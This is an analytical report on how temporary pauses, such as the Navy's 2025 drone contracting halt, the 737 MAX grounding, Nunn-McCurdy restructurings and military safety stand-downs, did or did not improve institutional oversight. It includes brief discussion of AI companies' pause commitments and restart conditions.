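# Short Pauses to Restructure Oversight: Evidence from the Military, Aviation, Laboratories and AI Companies

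## What is a short pause, and what would count as success?

In September 2025, US Navy Secretary John Phelan paused the Navy's contracting for drones and other robotic systems for 30 days while a team planned new offices to run them, according to Breaking Defense's *SECNAV moves to consolidate Navy's unmanned offices, pauses 'all' robotic contracting activities*. The pause could have improved the Navy's oversight of its drones or only delayed the contracts by a month.

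The same doubt applies to many other cases. A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to some or all of a program's activity. Armed forces, aviation regulators, laboratories, energy regulators and AI companies have used pauses, and some used the time to change who checks the work and how. A program's oversight structure is the people, powers, rules and resources that let an institution check the program and stop it. Judging a pause mostly means comparing that structure before and after.

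### Kinds of pause

Different fields use different terms for a pause. A stand-down is a military or laboratory pause, lasting from hours to months, for safety review and training. A grounding is an order barring a type of aircraft from flying until its operators meet stated conditions. A moratorium covers a whole field or industry rather than one organisation. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compared twelve moratoria, from nuclear testing to human cloning, and placed them somewhere between consent and prohibition, because afterwards the activity may resume as before, resume under limits, or be forbidden.

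A realignment moves programs, budgets or authority from existing offices to a new one. It doesn't require work to stop, but it often happens at the same time as a pause, which makes it hard to tell later what the pause contributed.

Herzog and Parson describe a moratorium by its scope, who adopts it, who must obey it, and the conditions that end it. Short pauses inside a single institution need a slightly more detailed description, with five features: who has authority to order the pause, what stops and what continues, how long the pause should last, what must be true before the work may resume (the restart condition), and who may grant exceptions. All five appear in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the two-page order that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in five months.

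The FAA had strong authority to ground the MAX. A statute lets its Administrator issue emergency orders that take effect immediately. An airline that flew the MAX anyway risked losing its certificate, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. Voluntary pauses are much harder to enforce. Herzog and Parson note that a group that binds only itself can often use only persuasion to hold its members to the agreement. Some orders also leave considerable discretion to the people who carry them out. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a stand-down on extremism across the US military but told commanders to choose a day within the next 60 days, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Stand-Down to Address Extremism in the Ranks*.

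The activities a pause allows matter as much as those it stops. When the FAA grounded the aircraft, it let those already in the air complete their next planned landing. It also allowed special permits for flights without passengers, for storage, repairs or production tests, and experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes. This let the work needed to end the grounding continue. Similarly, Herzog and Parson say that a moratorium meant to manage a risk has to cover the risky activity without blocking research into how to control it.

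Stopping the wrong part can be worse than stopping nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous activity, describes a fire on a parked oil train in Quebec one night in July 2013. Firefighters dealt with the fire and, following railway instructions, left the locomotive shut down. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, so the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed. Forty-seven people died in the fire and explosions.

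A "pause" may also stop very little. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. The company paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but Perez notes that development continued.

Some pauses are planned to last a day, while others have no planned end. Austin's stand-down took one day. Most of the moratoria that US cities, counties and townships place on projects such as wind farms last 6 to 12 months, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of a dataset covering 2018 to April 2026, and a few have no end date. The FAA's order also had no end date, and it remained in force for twenty months.

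A restart condition can be a date, an event, a decision, or a mixture of these. A date is easy to keep but doesn't show whether the work has become safer. A condition based on safety itself shows more, but someone has to judge whether it has been met, and it may never be. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX initially had a loose condition, which was that the order would end when the Administrator found it was no longer needed to address an emergency. By November 2020 the agency had turned this into specific design changes and training requirements. When it lifted the order, the FAA explained that the aircraft could not return to service immediately because the agency still had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training.

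AI laws, standards and company frameworks rarely specify conditions for restarting. Perez surveyed forty of them and found that seven had binding requirements to stop, but none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says Meta clearly commits to stopping development at a critical risk threshold but should give more detail on how the stop would work. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that a halt among states last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would specify the conditions for safe development. This seems sensible, but it depends heavily on the new organisation being ready, because otherwise the period would end with no conditions written down.

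Exceptions determine how much work a pause actually stops. The FAA allowed only narrow exceptions, with a stated purpose for each kind of flight. The Navy's acquisition executive could approve any drone contract during the 30-day pause. Neither arrangement is wrong in itself, but a pause with broad exceptions may stop only the work that no senior person urgently wants finished.

### Three outcomes

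The best outcome is that the program restarts with working oversight, meaning the institution can notice a problem, decide what to do about it and stop the work in some way it could not before.

In the "delay only" outcome, the work resumes under the same people with the same powers. This isn't always a failure. Grounding the MAX protected passengers from the first day, whether or not the FAA changed anything about itself. Delay may also be what those calling the pause want. Herzog and Parson observe that people inside a field may support a moratorium to calm public fears and head off heavier restrictions from outside. But the protection ends when the halt does, unless something else has changed by then.

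The third outcome is loss of control of the program, which covers two different failures. Either the institution can no longer decide whether, when or how the paused work resumes, or the work continues where the institution cannot see it.

In the internal form, the work stays stopped and those who paused it lose control of the decision to restart. Commercial whaling is the usual example. The 1982 amendment to the whaling convention paused it pending a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks, and an article in Just Security says the pause has since become a de facto ban. According to Herzog and Parson, the whaling commission's Scientific Committee repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risking extinction, and opponents of whaling responded by disputing its methods. Because their objection was largely one of principle, more science could not settle the argument. Many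 people think the ban is a good result. It is a loss of control only in the sense that the stated condition for restarting whaling no longer determined whether it restarted.

The external form is displacement, in which paused work moves to another team, company or country. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. According to Perez, a court blocked it, the department issued a second order to the same effect, and drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico. The department could not control what those rigs did elsewhere. If paused AI work moved, outsiders might not see it. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay on proposals to halt AI development, argues that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one, and that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances.

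A pause can have more than one of these outcomes. For example, a regulator might build an excellent new office while half the industry it oversees moves abroad.

### Five tests

To tell working oversight from a new organisation chart, it helps to ask the same things of every case.

1. Is there a named owner with real authority? One person or office should answer for the oversight and control something the program needs, such as money, a licence or a signature. A committee that can only advise does not pass.
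2. Did the institution write down a restart condition, and did the program meet it? Both halves matter. Institutions can waive a condition under pressure, or rewrite it at the end to fit whatever they have managed to do.
3. Can the overseer stop the work again? A power that lapses when the pause ends leaves the program where it started. After the MAX grounding the FAA kept the job of certifying every new MAX built since the order, so it could still refuse an individual aircraft.
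4. Are there staff and money? This is the easiest part to promise and probably the easiest to check, since budgets and headcounts leave records.
5. Did the structure survive for two years? What has to survive is the function. An office can change its name and keep its powers, or keep its name and lose them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses five similar criteria to judge progress on the government operations in its *High Risk List*: leadership commitment, capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. The *High Risk List* defines capacity as people and resources, almost the same wording as the fourth test. GAO has no equivalent of the second or third test, presumably because the operations on its list seldom stop.

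GAO's grading is also worth borrowing. *Key Actions to Make Progress Addressing High-Risk Issues* rates each criterion as met, partially met (some of the necessary actions taken, but not all) or not met (few or none), and an area must meet all five to leave the list. Oversight should likewise count as fully working only if it passes all five tests. Few real cases will meet that standard, and many tests will be rated "partially met".

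The two-year line is somewhat arbitrary, but there are reasons to draw it around there. GAO's *Heightened Attention Could Save Billions More and Improve Government Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2025) reports that ten high-risk areas had improved since 2023 while three had slipped back, including Pentagon weapons buying, so two years is evidently long enough for progress to be reversed. It also attributes the inclusion of twenty areas on the list partly to skills gaps or short staffing. The Navy announced another restructuring of its drone management in August 2026, eleven months after its pause, according to the Department of the Navy (2026). Pauses from late 2025 and 2026 are too recent to pass the fifth test, and at best they have not failed it yet.

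The five tests measure whether anyone is in a position to catch the next fault. This is weaker than measuring safety directly, because an institution could pass all five and still miss the fault, but the record usually has enough evidence to determine it.

### Why the cases are hard to compare

Pauses follow crises. The Marine Corps ordered its squadrons into an "operational pause" in 2016 after several aviation mishaps within a few weeks, as Forsling (2016), in *Safety Standdowns Aren't Working*, describes. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Weight Handling Pause* likewise puts a Navy-wide pause under Admiral John Richardson down to "a trend of tragic events". The MAX order came three days after the second crash. A crisis also brings investigators, angry legislators and money, any of which might produce reform without a pause. (Accidents cluster by chance as well, so a bad month tends to give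 way to a better one whatever anybody does.)

Rules can change quickly without a general halt, as they did after the Lac-Mégantic derailment. Seventeen days after the accident, Transport Canada ordered railways to secure unattended locomotives and forbade them to leave trains carrying dangerous goods unattended on main track. If Canada had stopped all oil trains for those seventeen days, people would very likely credit the stop with the new rules.

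Research on moratoria also favors famous cases over ordinary ones. Herzog and Parson found the earlier literature "strikingly thin", with most studies describing a single moratorium and none drawing on more than two. Their own twelve cases had to have attracted significant debate and an adequate literature, a reasonable requirement that excludes little-known cases. Local governments, for example, adopt moratoria by formal vote, usually with a commitment to study the effects and write permanent rules before time runs out. These may do better than the famous cases because the rule-writing is planned from the start, or they may fail without attracting notice, so it is hard to tell whether the focus on famous cases makes moratoria look more or less successful than they are.

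The pause and the reform are separate acts. Herzog and Parson call a moratorium "only the first step" toward managing a risk, with assessment, rule-making and the decision to resume still to come. Judging a pause a success therefore requires explaining how it helped the reform. It might free people who would otherwise be busy running the program. It might keep an activity from growing faster than it can be assessed. Or it might give the overseer leverage, since the people running a program have a strong reason to accept new rules if they cannot restart without them.

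The question for each case is therefore whether the same structure would have come about without the halt. No one can know for certain, but some evidence helps. The halt probably added little if a plan for the new office already existed before the pause, or if a similar institution made the same change while its work continued. It probably mattered a great deal if the program's managers had resisted the change for years and gave in only when they needed permission to restart. Where there is no evidence either way, the safer guess is that the crisis, not the pause, produced the reform.

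## What did the Navy's 30-day pause do for oversight of its drone programs?

By September 2025 the Navy had researched drones for several decades but had turned few of them into programs that supplied the fleet. According to GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), this was partly because drones competed for funds with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, which left little for them. GAO also blamed turnover among senior leaders, which kept interrupting changes to the Navy's structure for buying drones. Senior officials had recognised for more than a decade that the Navy needed a different structure.

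GAO first reported this in a classified version in March 2025, after interviewing more than 200 officials. It recommended that the Navy manage its drones as a single portfolio with consistent leadership, and the Navy agreed. So the main idea behind Phelan's reorganisation was about six months old when he began the pause.

### The memo of 3 September 2025

Phelan created a deputy assistant secretary for robotic and autonomous systems, a program executive office to run individual programs, and a portfolio acquisition executive responsible for all of them. Until then, Naval Sea Systems Command oversaw drone boats and submersibles, while Naval Air Systems Command oversaw drone aircraft. Breaking Defense noted that the memo did not make clear whether the two commands' drone portfolios would merge.

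Vice Admiral Seiko Okano, military deputy to the Navy's acquisition executive (the assistant secretary in charge of buying), was responsible for the design work and had 30 days to prepare a briefing for Phelan's decision. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Phelan orders major shakeup in Navy's robotic, autonomous systems enterprise*, Phelan wanted the briefing to include an organisation chart, a schedule for moving programs and closing old offices, an estimate of the staff required, and fewer budget lines. He also wanted funding, requirements, contracting and cybersecurity approval to run as one process.

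Nearly all of this concerns buying drones faster and with less confusion. The listed aims don't include safety or testing. "Oversight" here therefore mostly means control over money, schedules and contractors' performance, which is narrower than what the FAA needed from the 737 MAX grounding.

While Okano's team worked, every buying organisation in the department had to stop making acquisition decisions and taking contracting actions on drones. The order covered modifications to existing contracts as well as new awards. Programs use modifications to add money to a contract, extend it or change the design, so the halt could also affect drones already in development. Contractors could presumably keep doing work the Navy had already ordered.

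The acquisition executive could approve exceptions. Jason Potter had been performing the executive's duties since July 2025, according to the U.S. Navy, and Okano was his deputy. The same office therefore designed the new structure and decided which contracts could go ahead during the pause. This was convenient because its staff knew the programs, but it left no outside body with a reason to count the exceptions.

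Phelan expected the new offices to begin operating within 90 days, which meant by 2 December.

### Did the pause end on time?

The 30 days ended on 3 October 2025. There is no known announcement that contracting resumed, nor any known count of exceptions or list of delayed contracts.

Phelan had tied the halt to the analysis, so the two should have ended together. But the Navy's plan was still a draft marked "pre-decisional" on 27 October, according to *Draft memo* (Wilson, 2025). Either the Navy resumed contracting before it had settled the new structure, or the pause lasted longer than 30 days. The first seems more likely, because contractors would probably have complained publicly about an overrun of several weeks, but this is a guess.

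The Navy awarded at least one large drone contract during the pause. In late September, Seasats, a San Diego startup, won a contract worth up to $89.2 million for small uncrewed boats. Defense Daily's *Seasats Nabs Its Largest Award For USVs With $89 Million Navy Contract* quotes the company's chief executive as expecting to supply "low hundreds" of them to the Marine Corps. The buyer was a Navy engineering center, Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic, according to Defence Industries' *Seasats Awarded $89M U.S. Navy SBIR Phase 3 IDIQ Contract* (2025). Potter may have approved the contract as an exception, or the center may have decided that the memo didn't apply. An exception could have been sensible, since the boats already existed and the Marines wanted them, but a production contract for a few hundred drone boats is a clear example of what the pause was supposed to stop.

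Exceptions were likely because the pause covered nearly all of September, the last month of the US fiscal year, when agencies hurry to sign contracts before their money expires.

Any delay to the drone programs is also hard to trace to a cause, because federal funding lapsed three days before the pause was due to end. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, gave the date of the lapse as 30 September in a letter to its contractors. If a drone contract slipped from September to November, the pause, the funding lapse or both could have caused it.

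### The plan and the first portfolio head

Under the October draft, the new portfolio office would absorb 66 programs from six program executive offices and 18 program offices, and sort them into six project offices, according to Defense Daily's *Navy's New Unmanned Acquisition Office Set To Absorb 66 Programs*. Four of the project offices would cover undersea, surface, air and ground drones respectively, a fifth would handle sensors and payloads, and the sixth would handle "enablers", meaning shared technology.

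Even so, much of the money stayed outside the new office's control. *Rolling Out PAEs, DRPMs, and Tech Areas*, from the newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition, puts the office's portfolio at about $19 billion over five years and says that it left out three large aircraft programs worth about $15.3 billion. On those figures, the three programs made up roughly 45 percent of the combined spending.

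According to Defense Daily's *Navy Looks To Cancel Orca XLUUV And GARC USV Programs*, the draft also proposed cancelling two programs for underperformance and moving their money to alternatives. The programs were Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine built by Boeing, and a small reconnaissance boat from BlackSea Technologies. This is probably the best evidence that the analysis improved oversight, because someone had compared programs that separate offices used to manage and was willing to say which should end. The cancellations were only proposed, however, and ThinkTankWeekly's *Navy Taps Project Overmatch Chief to Lead New Drone Effort* (2025), a summary of a news report from 18 December, still lists Orca among the programs that the new portfolio head would run. It also puts the total at nearly 50 programs, so the portfolio seems to have shrunk by about a quarter since October.

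The Navy opened the office in December, close to its 90-day target, with Rebecca Gassler as portfolio head. She also stayed on as deputy director of Project Overmatch, a Navy networking effort.

The post had real authority on paper. According to the U.S. Navy, Potter said portfolio executives have direct control over program offices and the technical, contracting and sustainment work that supports them. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in 2025, had already defined the role as having authority over a portfolio's plans, budgets and execution. GAO notes that the same act repealed a 2021 provision requiring the Navy's lead official for buying autonomous technology to be an existing program executive officer. GAO had complained that this restriction kept the job from going to someone with enough authority to do it. The legal definition of the role, which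 did not require a contracting pause, may well outlast the rest of the reorganisation.

In March 2026 the Navy added five portfolio executives for areas such as surface ships and submarines (Breaking Defense, *Navy unveils acquisition reform, establishes five more PAE organizations*, 2026).

On 5 August 2026, the Navy removed Gassler after eight months and created another post, a direct-reporting portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems. It gave no reason for removing her. Christopher Miller took over both her post and the new one in an acting capacity. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again* says he added these duties to his existing job running the portfolio for surface ships.

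The other people behind the 2025 memo were replaced too. Hung Cao had succeeded Phelan as acting secretary by August, and the Navy replaced Potter as acquisition chief during 2026. GAO's complaint about leadership turnover applies about as well to the year after the pause as to the decade before it. In June 2026 GAO acknowledged that the Navy had taken some steps that could help, but still listed all three of its recommendations as open: organise drones as a portfolio, plan for faster and more iterative development, and define who is responsible for what.

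### Two more layers above the Navy

Meanwhile the Pentagon was reorganising drones across all the services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 29 June 2026 that put most of them under one office, which reports to his deputy. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, reports that the office decides whether each of its programs advances to the next stage of development, can order the services to move money between programs, and can stop any system from reaching the field. It is also exempt from hiring freezes.

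These oversight powers are much stronger than any in Phelan's memo, but they came nine months later, from a different authority, and with no reported halt in contracting. They also don't cover the largest programs or the Navy's most prominent drone program, a crewless ship called the medium unmanned surface vessel. Those stay with the services. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy creates new robotic and autonomous systems DRPM* (2026), the Pentagon office covers nearly all other uncrewed vessels. Within eight months of the Navy putting its drones under one official, a higher office had taken authority over many of them.

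Another change is due in 2027. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Planners intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs authorization from Congress, but the planners wrote that if Congress doesn't act in time, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It is too early to tell how the command would divide work with the Pentagon office or Miller's office.

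### The medium unmanned vessel

The vessel program is the best available test of how the new Navy office performed, because the office ran the entire competition.

In July 2025, five weeks before the pause, the Navy invited bids for an earlier design, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which was to carry large containerized payloads. It later cancelled that program and opened a replacement on 26 March 2026. Gassler explained that the first program served one specific mission while the second covered a wider range, according to Defense News. The change was expensive for Blue Water Autonomy, which had already invested in building a vessel for the first program.

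Bidding in the new competition closed on 17 April, and on 1 June the Navy named seven companies that could bring vessels to sea trials. In late September it chose three of them to build 30 vessels at around $40 million each, according to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026). Six months from invitation to contract is fast for a new class of naval vessel, and that speed is probably the best argument for the reorganisation.

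Two excluded companies, Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, sued on 14 July. Saildrone said it had learned of its exclusion from a news article. The Navy had found Saildrone's bid non-compliant on three grounds, but dropped two of them after the company challenged the decision. The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN's New Procurement Evaluation Program* reported in November that Judge Philip Hadji of the US Court of Federal Claims had then ruled for Saildrone, finding that the Navy had "engaged in disparate treatment".

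Hadji ordered the Navy to re-evaluate Saildrone's bid using the criteria it had applied to the other bidders. Until then, the Navy may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the program's $2.1 billion to production. The 30 vessels already chosen should cost about $1.2 billion, so they probably fit under the limit.

This is itself a small pause, and it is better designed than Phelan's. It withholds a stated sum, leaves existing work alone and ends when the Navy completes a specific task. It also came from outside the Navy. The new office had centralized authority to move quickly, and when it treated a bidder unfairly, a court corrected it.

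### A pause governed by statute

Phelan chose to pause, chose the length and could have called it off. The Nunn-McCurdy law, which Congress first passed in 1982, instead sets fixed thresholds for cost growth in the Pentagon's largest weapons programs. A program's cost per unit is measured against two baselines, the original estimate and the current one. A rise of 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original is a "significant" breach, and the Pentagon must notify Congress. A rise of 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original is a "critical" breach, and the program is presumed to end unless the Secretary of Defense acts.

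To save the program, the Pentagon has to go through several steps.

1. It investigates the root cause of the cost growth.
2. It reassesses the program, including what it would cost to finish and what the alternatives are.
3. The Secretary certifies to Congress that the program is essential to national security, that no acceptable alternative costs less, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program matters more than whatever will lose money to pay for it, and that its management can control costs. The deadline is 60 days after the program's cost report is due.
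4. The Pentagon restructures the program to deal with the root cause and revokes its most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a stage of development.
5. Until the program earns a new approval, it may not sign new contracts, take up options or widen existing contracts. The official who grants milestones can allow exceptions where the restructuring needs them, and cannot delegate that power.

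The fifth step is a contracting pause that, like Phelan's, allows exceptions. But it ends when there is a decision about the program, not on a set date, and its exceptions have to serve the restructuring.

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the land-based nuclear missile. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's cost per missile had risen by at least 37 percent. By July, after the full review, the Pentagon put the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate of $77.7 billion. Most of the growth came from the silos, launch centers and cabling, and much less from the missile. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified the program, revoked its Milestone B approval, which had let it enter full engineering development, and ordered a restructuring.

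Development of the missile continued. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the program had stacked a complete inert missile and was preparing for a first flight test in 2027. The restructuring concentrated on the ground works, where the problem was. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force now plans to build new silos instead of refitting Minuteman silos, and may buy land for 120 of them. This change resulted from the root-cause review.

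It has also taken a long time. In February 2026 the Pentagon expected to decide on a new Milestone B by the end of the year and to have the missile in service in the early 2030s, according to Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. In September, more than two years after LaPlante revoked the approval, the new cost figures still weren't ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Delay also creates risks, because the Air Force has to keep the Minuteman III working until Sentinel replaces it. A GAO report raised this concern, along with delays in Sentinel's software, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*.

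### The five tests

| Test | Navy drones | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority | Partially met: strong post on paper, acting holder with other jobs | Met: one official must personally grant the new milestone |
| Restart condition, written and met | Not met: a time limit only, and no record of how the pause ended | Partially met: written in law, decision still pending in autumn 2026 |
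| Power to stop the work again | Partially met: the Pentagon office can block most drones, but not the medium vessel | Met: another critical breach restarts the process |
| Staff and money | Partially met: large budget, staffing unclear | Partially met: permanent cost analysts, but new estimates are late |
| Survived two years | Too early: restructured after eleven months | Met: the revocation outlasted a change of administration |

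Sentinel does better, though its scores make the pause look somewhat more effective than it was. The cost analysts, the milestone system and the power to revoke approval all existed before 2024, so the law could use them without having to build a new oversight structure. That is a much easier job than Phelan's.

The law has weaknesses too. The Pentagon has usually certified programs that reach a critical breach and has cancelled few of them. A restructured program also gets a new, higher baseline, so Sentinel's costs would have to climb well past the 2024 estimate to trigger the process again. Because only cost growth triggers it, Nunn-McCurdy would not stop a program that treated its bidders unfairly or built something useless on budget.

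The Navy's pause itself probably contributed little. GAO had recommended a single portfolio in March 2025, and the Pentagon then told the services to appoint portfolio executives anyway as part of its wider acquisition overhaul. The drone office was the Navy's first attempt at one, according to Wilson (2025), in *Navy's RAS office is first step in implementing PAE structure*. The Army announced six such executives in November 2025 and the Navy announced five more in March 2026, and neither appears to have stopped its contracting to do so. The pause may have usefully kept offices that were about to close from committing money in their last weeks, but there is no public evidence either way.

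### Failure or correction?

The case for calling the reorganisation a failure begins with the Navy's earlier attempts to reorganise its drone programs. In 2015 the Navy created a deputy assistant secretary for unmanned systems, nearly the same post that Phelan created in 2025. sUAS News' *Secretary Of Drones* (2015) quotes a congressional staffer who worried that it was "just creating more bureaucracy". That November the Navy also opened a central directorate for unmanned warfare, which took over drone development from several other directorates, according to C4ISRNET's *Office N99 shows growing power of unmanned vehicles* (2016). The Navy closed the directorate after about a year and moved its programs elsewhere, according to USNI News' *Navy Eliminates Unmanned Systems Office, Moves Programs to Other Directorates*. ExecutiveGov reported a Navy spokeswoman as saying that this would help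 to "mainstream" drones alongside crewed systems. In 2021 Navy leaders published a plan to reorganise drone development around capabilities, but GAO found that they had not carried it out by March 2025.

On this view, the Navy keeps centralizing and dispersing the same programs, citing the same fragmentation each time, and loses experienced managers and its suppliers' trust with every round. The Maritime Executive reports that the repeated changes have confused companies and led to bid protests.

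The August 2026 change arguably builds on the first attempt rather than undoing it. Phelan had described the portfolio office as a "pathfinding organization" for trying out the idea, so some adjustment was likely. Gassler's post still exists, but the Navy added a manager who brings requirements and buying together and reports to the undersecretary rather than the acquisition chief. The Department of the Navy says it copied the arrangement from its submarine programs. William Toti, who was performing the undersecretary's duties, had helped set up the submarine arrangement and has long argued for a single executive who reports directly to top leadership.

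This reply is fairly convincing about the structure. A portfolio head who controls contracts but not requirements can easily end up buying the wrong thing efficiently, and the switch from one vessel program to another suggests that requirements were unsettled. The reply is less convincing about the people. The Navy has never said what Gassler's office got wrong, so outsiders can't check whether the new post fixes it. The choice of Miller as successor is also awkward, because he took on the drones while running the Navy's surface-ship portfolio. When the Navy was closing an earlier office for unmanned systems, a commentary in Defense Daily warned against giving drones to the managers of traditional crewed platforms, saying they would put drones through the same slow process, though Miller may prove that wrong.

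## Do military safety stand-downs have lasting effects?

Unlike Phelan's pause, most military pauses follow accidents, halt flying or sailing, and end within days. A senior commander usually gives the order, and individual units carry it out.

### What units do

The Army's stand-down of April 2023 is a typical example. Two soldiers had died in a helicopter crash in Alabama in February, nine when two Black Hawks collided in Kentucky in March, and three in a crash involving two Apaches in Alaska on 27 April. General James McConville, the Army's top officer, then grounded all Army pilots until they had completed a 24-hour stand-down, according to *Army grounds helicopter fleet for force-wide safety stand down* (Winkie, 2023). Active-duty units had a week to do this, and the National Guard and Reserve had until the end of May. Crews on critical missions could keep flying but still had to do the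 training.

The generals commanding each base led the sessions and invited junior soldiers to suggest changes in their own units. Crews went over flight planning, maintenance and how to fly safely in groups. The Army also said it would review how commanders approve risky flights and how they choose and brief crews, according to Breaking Defense (2023). At Fort Novosel in Alabama, a brigade commander told soldiers to listen to their instructor pilots and "write that stuff down" (U.S. Army, *Fort Novosel conducts safety stand-down*).

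Units could fly again once their commanders reported that the training was complete. This condition only confirmed attendance. The Army could hardly have checked for more, because it saw no pattern linking the Alaska and Kentucky crashes and so had no particular fault to correct.

### The Navy's pause after two collisions

A one-day halt may still matter if it leads to something longer. On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The same day, Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, ordered an operational pause. Fleets around the world were to stop for about a day, at times their commanders chose, to review the basics of safe operation.

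Richardson also ordered a review led by Admiral Philip Davidson, which the Navy published that November as the *Comprehensive Review*. It covered the two collisions and two less serious accidents earlier in the year. Navy Secretary Richard Spencer commissioned a second study, the *Strategic Readiness Review*, which appeared in December and traced the problems to decades of decisions about budgets, staffing and command.

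Investigators found problems that a day of discussion could not have fixed. GAO told Congress in September 2017 that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. Commanders had been approving plans that let ships sail despite expired certifications. The National Transportation Safety Board later blamed the McCain collision on the Navy's lack of effective operational oversight.

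The Navy cancelled those plans and set up a command in Japan to oversee the training and certification of ships there. It gave its ship drivers more training and tested their skills at several points in their careers. It also removed senior officers, starting with the commander of the Seventh Fleet two days after the McCain collision. Ships kept sailing while most of these changes took effect.

Later audits found that the Navy had changed its training much more than its staffing. In 2019 GAO reported that the Navy had expanded training in ship handling but had not properly planned how to find out whether it worked. The 2017 reviews had identified tired, undersized crews as a problem, but GAO found in 2021 that the shortage of enlisted crew on surface ships had grown from about 8 percent in late 2016 to about 15 percent in late 2020.

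### Army accident rates before and after

The table shows the Army's Class A flight accidents by fiscal year (October to September). The Army counts an accident as Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or causes at least $2.5 million in damage. The figures come from an April 2024 briefing, the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on Aviation safety stand-up* (2024), and the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025).

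| Period | Class A flight accidents | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Fiscal 2023 (stand-down in April and May) | 9 | 1.08 |
| Fiscal 2024, to 10 April | 12 | 3.22 |
| Fiscal 2024, after new training in April | 3 | 0.86 |
| Fiscal 2024, whole year | 15 | 1.90 |

The rate in 2022 was a record low, so some increase was likely. But within a year of the stand-down, the Army had more serious flight accidents in just over six months than in all of fiscal 2023. If the stand-down made flying safer, the effect was either brief or too small to offset whatever was making it more dangerous.

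In April 2024 the Army ordered a "stand-up" instead of another stand-down. Units kept flying but also did four to six hours of training on specific topics. Major General Walter Rugen told reporters that a "quick trigger stand down" would not necessarily focus on the right topics. Commanders had also asked for flexibility, and the National Guard had just finished a stand-down of its own. Specialists in safety, maintenance and flying standards were to visit units afterwards to check what crews had learned.

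The new training was based on better evidence. The Combat Readiness Center, which investigates Army accidents, had examined five crashes in which newer Apaches spun to the right at high power and low speed. Flight recorders showed that none of the crews had pushed the left pedal all the way down, a mistake that training can correct.

After the stand-up the accident rate fell to 0.86, close to the 2019 to 2023 average of 0.84. This rate seems to be based on only three accidents, so the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. The fall is therefore weak evidence that focused training works better than a halt.

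### Why accidents fall after a stand-down anyway

Suppose a service has 10 serious accidents a year, each independent of the others. This is realistic: the Naval Safety Command (2026) gives the Navy's ten-year average as 10.8 Class A aviation accidents a year. The monthly average is then 10/12, or about 0.83. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of each monthly total:

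- no accidents: 43.5 percent
- one accident: 36.2 percent
- two accidents: 15.1 percent
- three or more: 5.2 percent

Over five years, the service should expect about three months with at least three accidents each, even if its safety has not changed. Each of these months will look like a crisis, and a commander may well order a stand-down.

The expected number for the following month is still 0.83. Months with three or more accidents average 3.2, so accidents will typically fall by about three-quarters the next month even if the commander does nothing. This is called regression to the mean. Commanders who order a stand-down after every bad month will nearly always see an improvement, and could sincerely conclude that stand-downs work.

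According to its monthly counts for fiscal 2024, the Army had three Class A accidents in November 2023 and none in December, then four in August 2024 and none in September. It held no force-wide stand-down in either November or August, but if it had, the stand-downs would have appeared to cause the drops that followed.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the Army's accidents in fiscal 2024, though. The Army had 15 Class A flight accidents that year, when its 2019 to 2023 average would have predicted six or seven. Chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one year in 200. The Combat Readiness Center identified a likely contributor. Average flight experience in the active force fell by about 300 hours per aviator between 2013 and 2023, a loss that a one-day stand-down can't make up.

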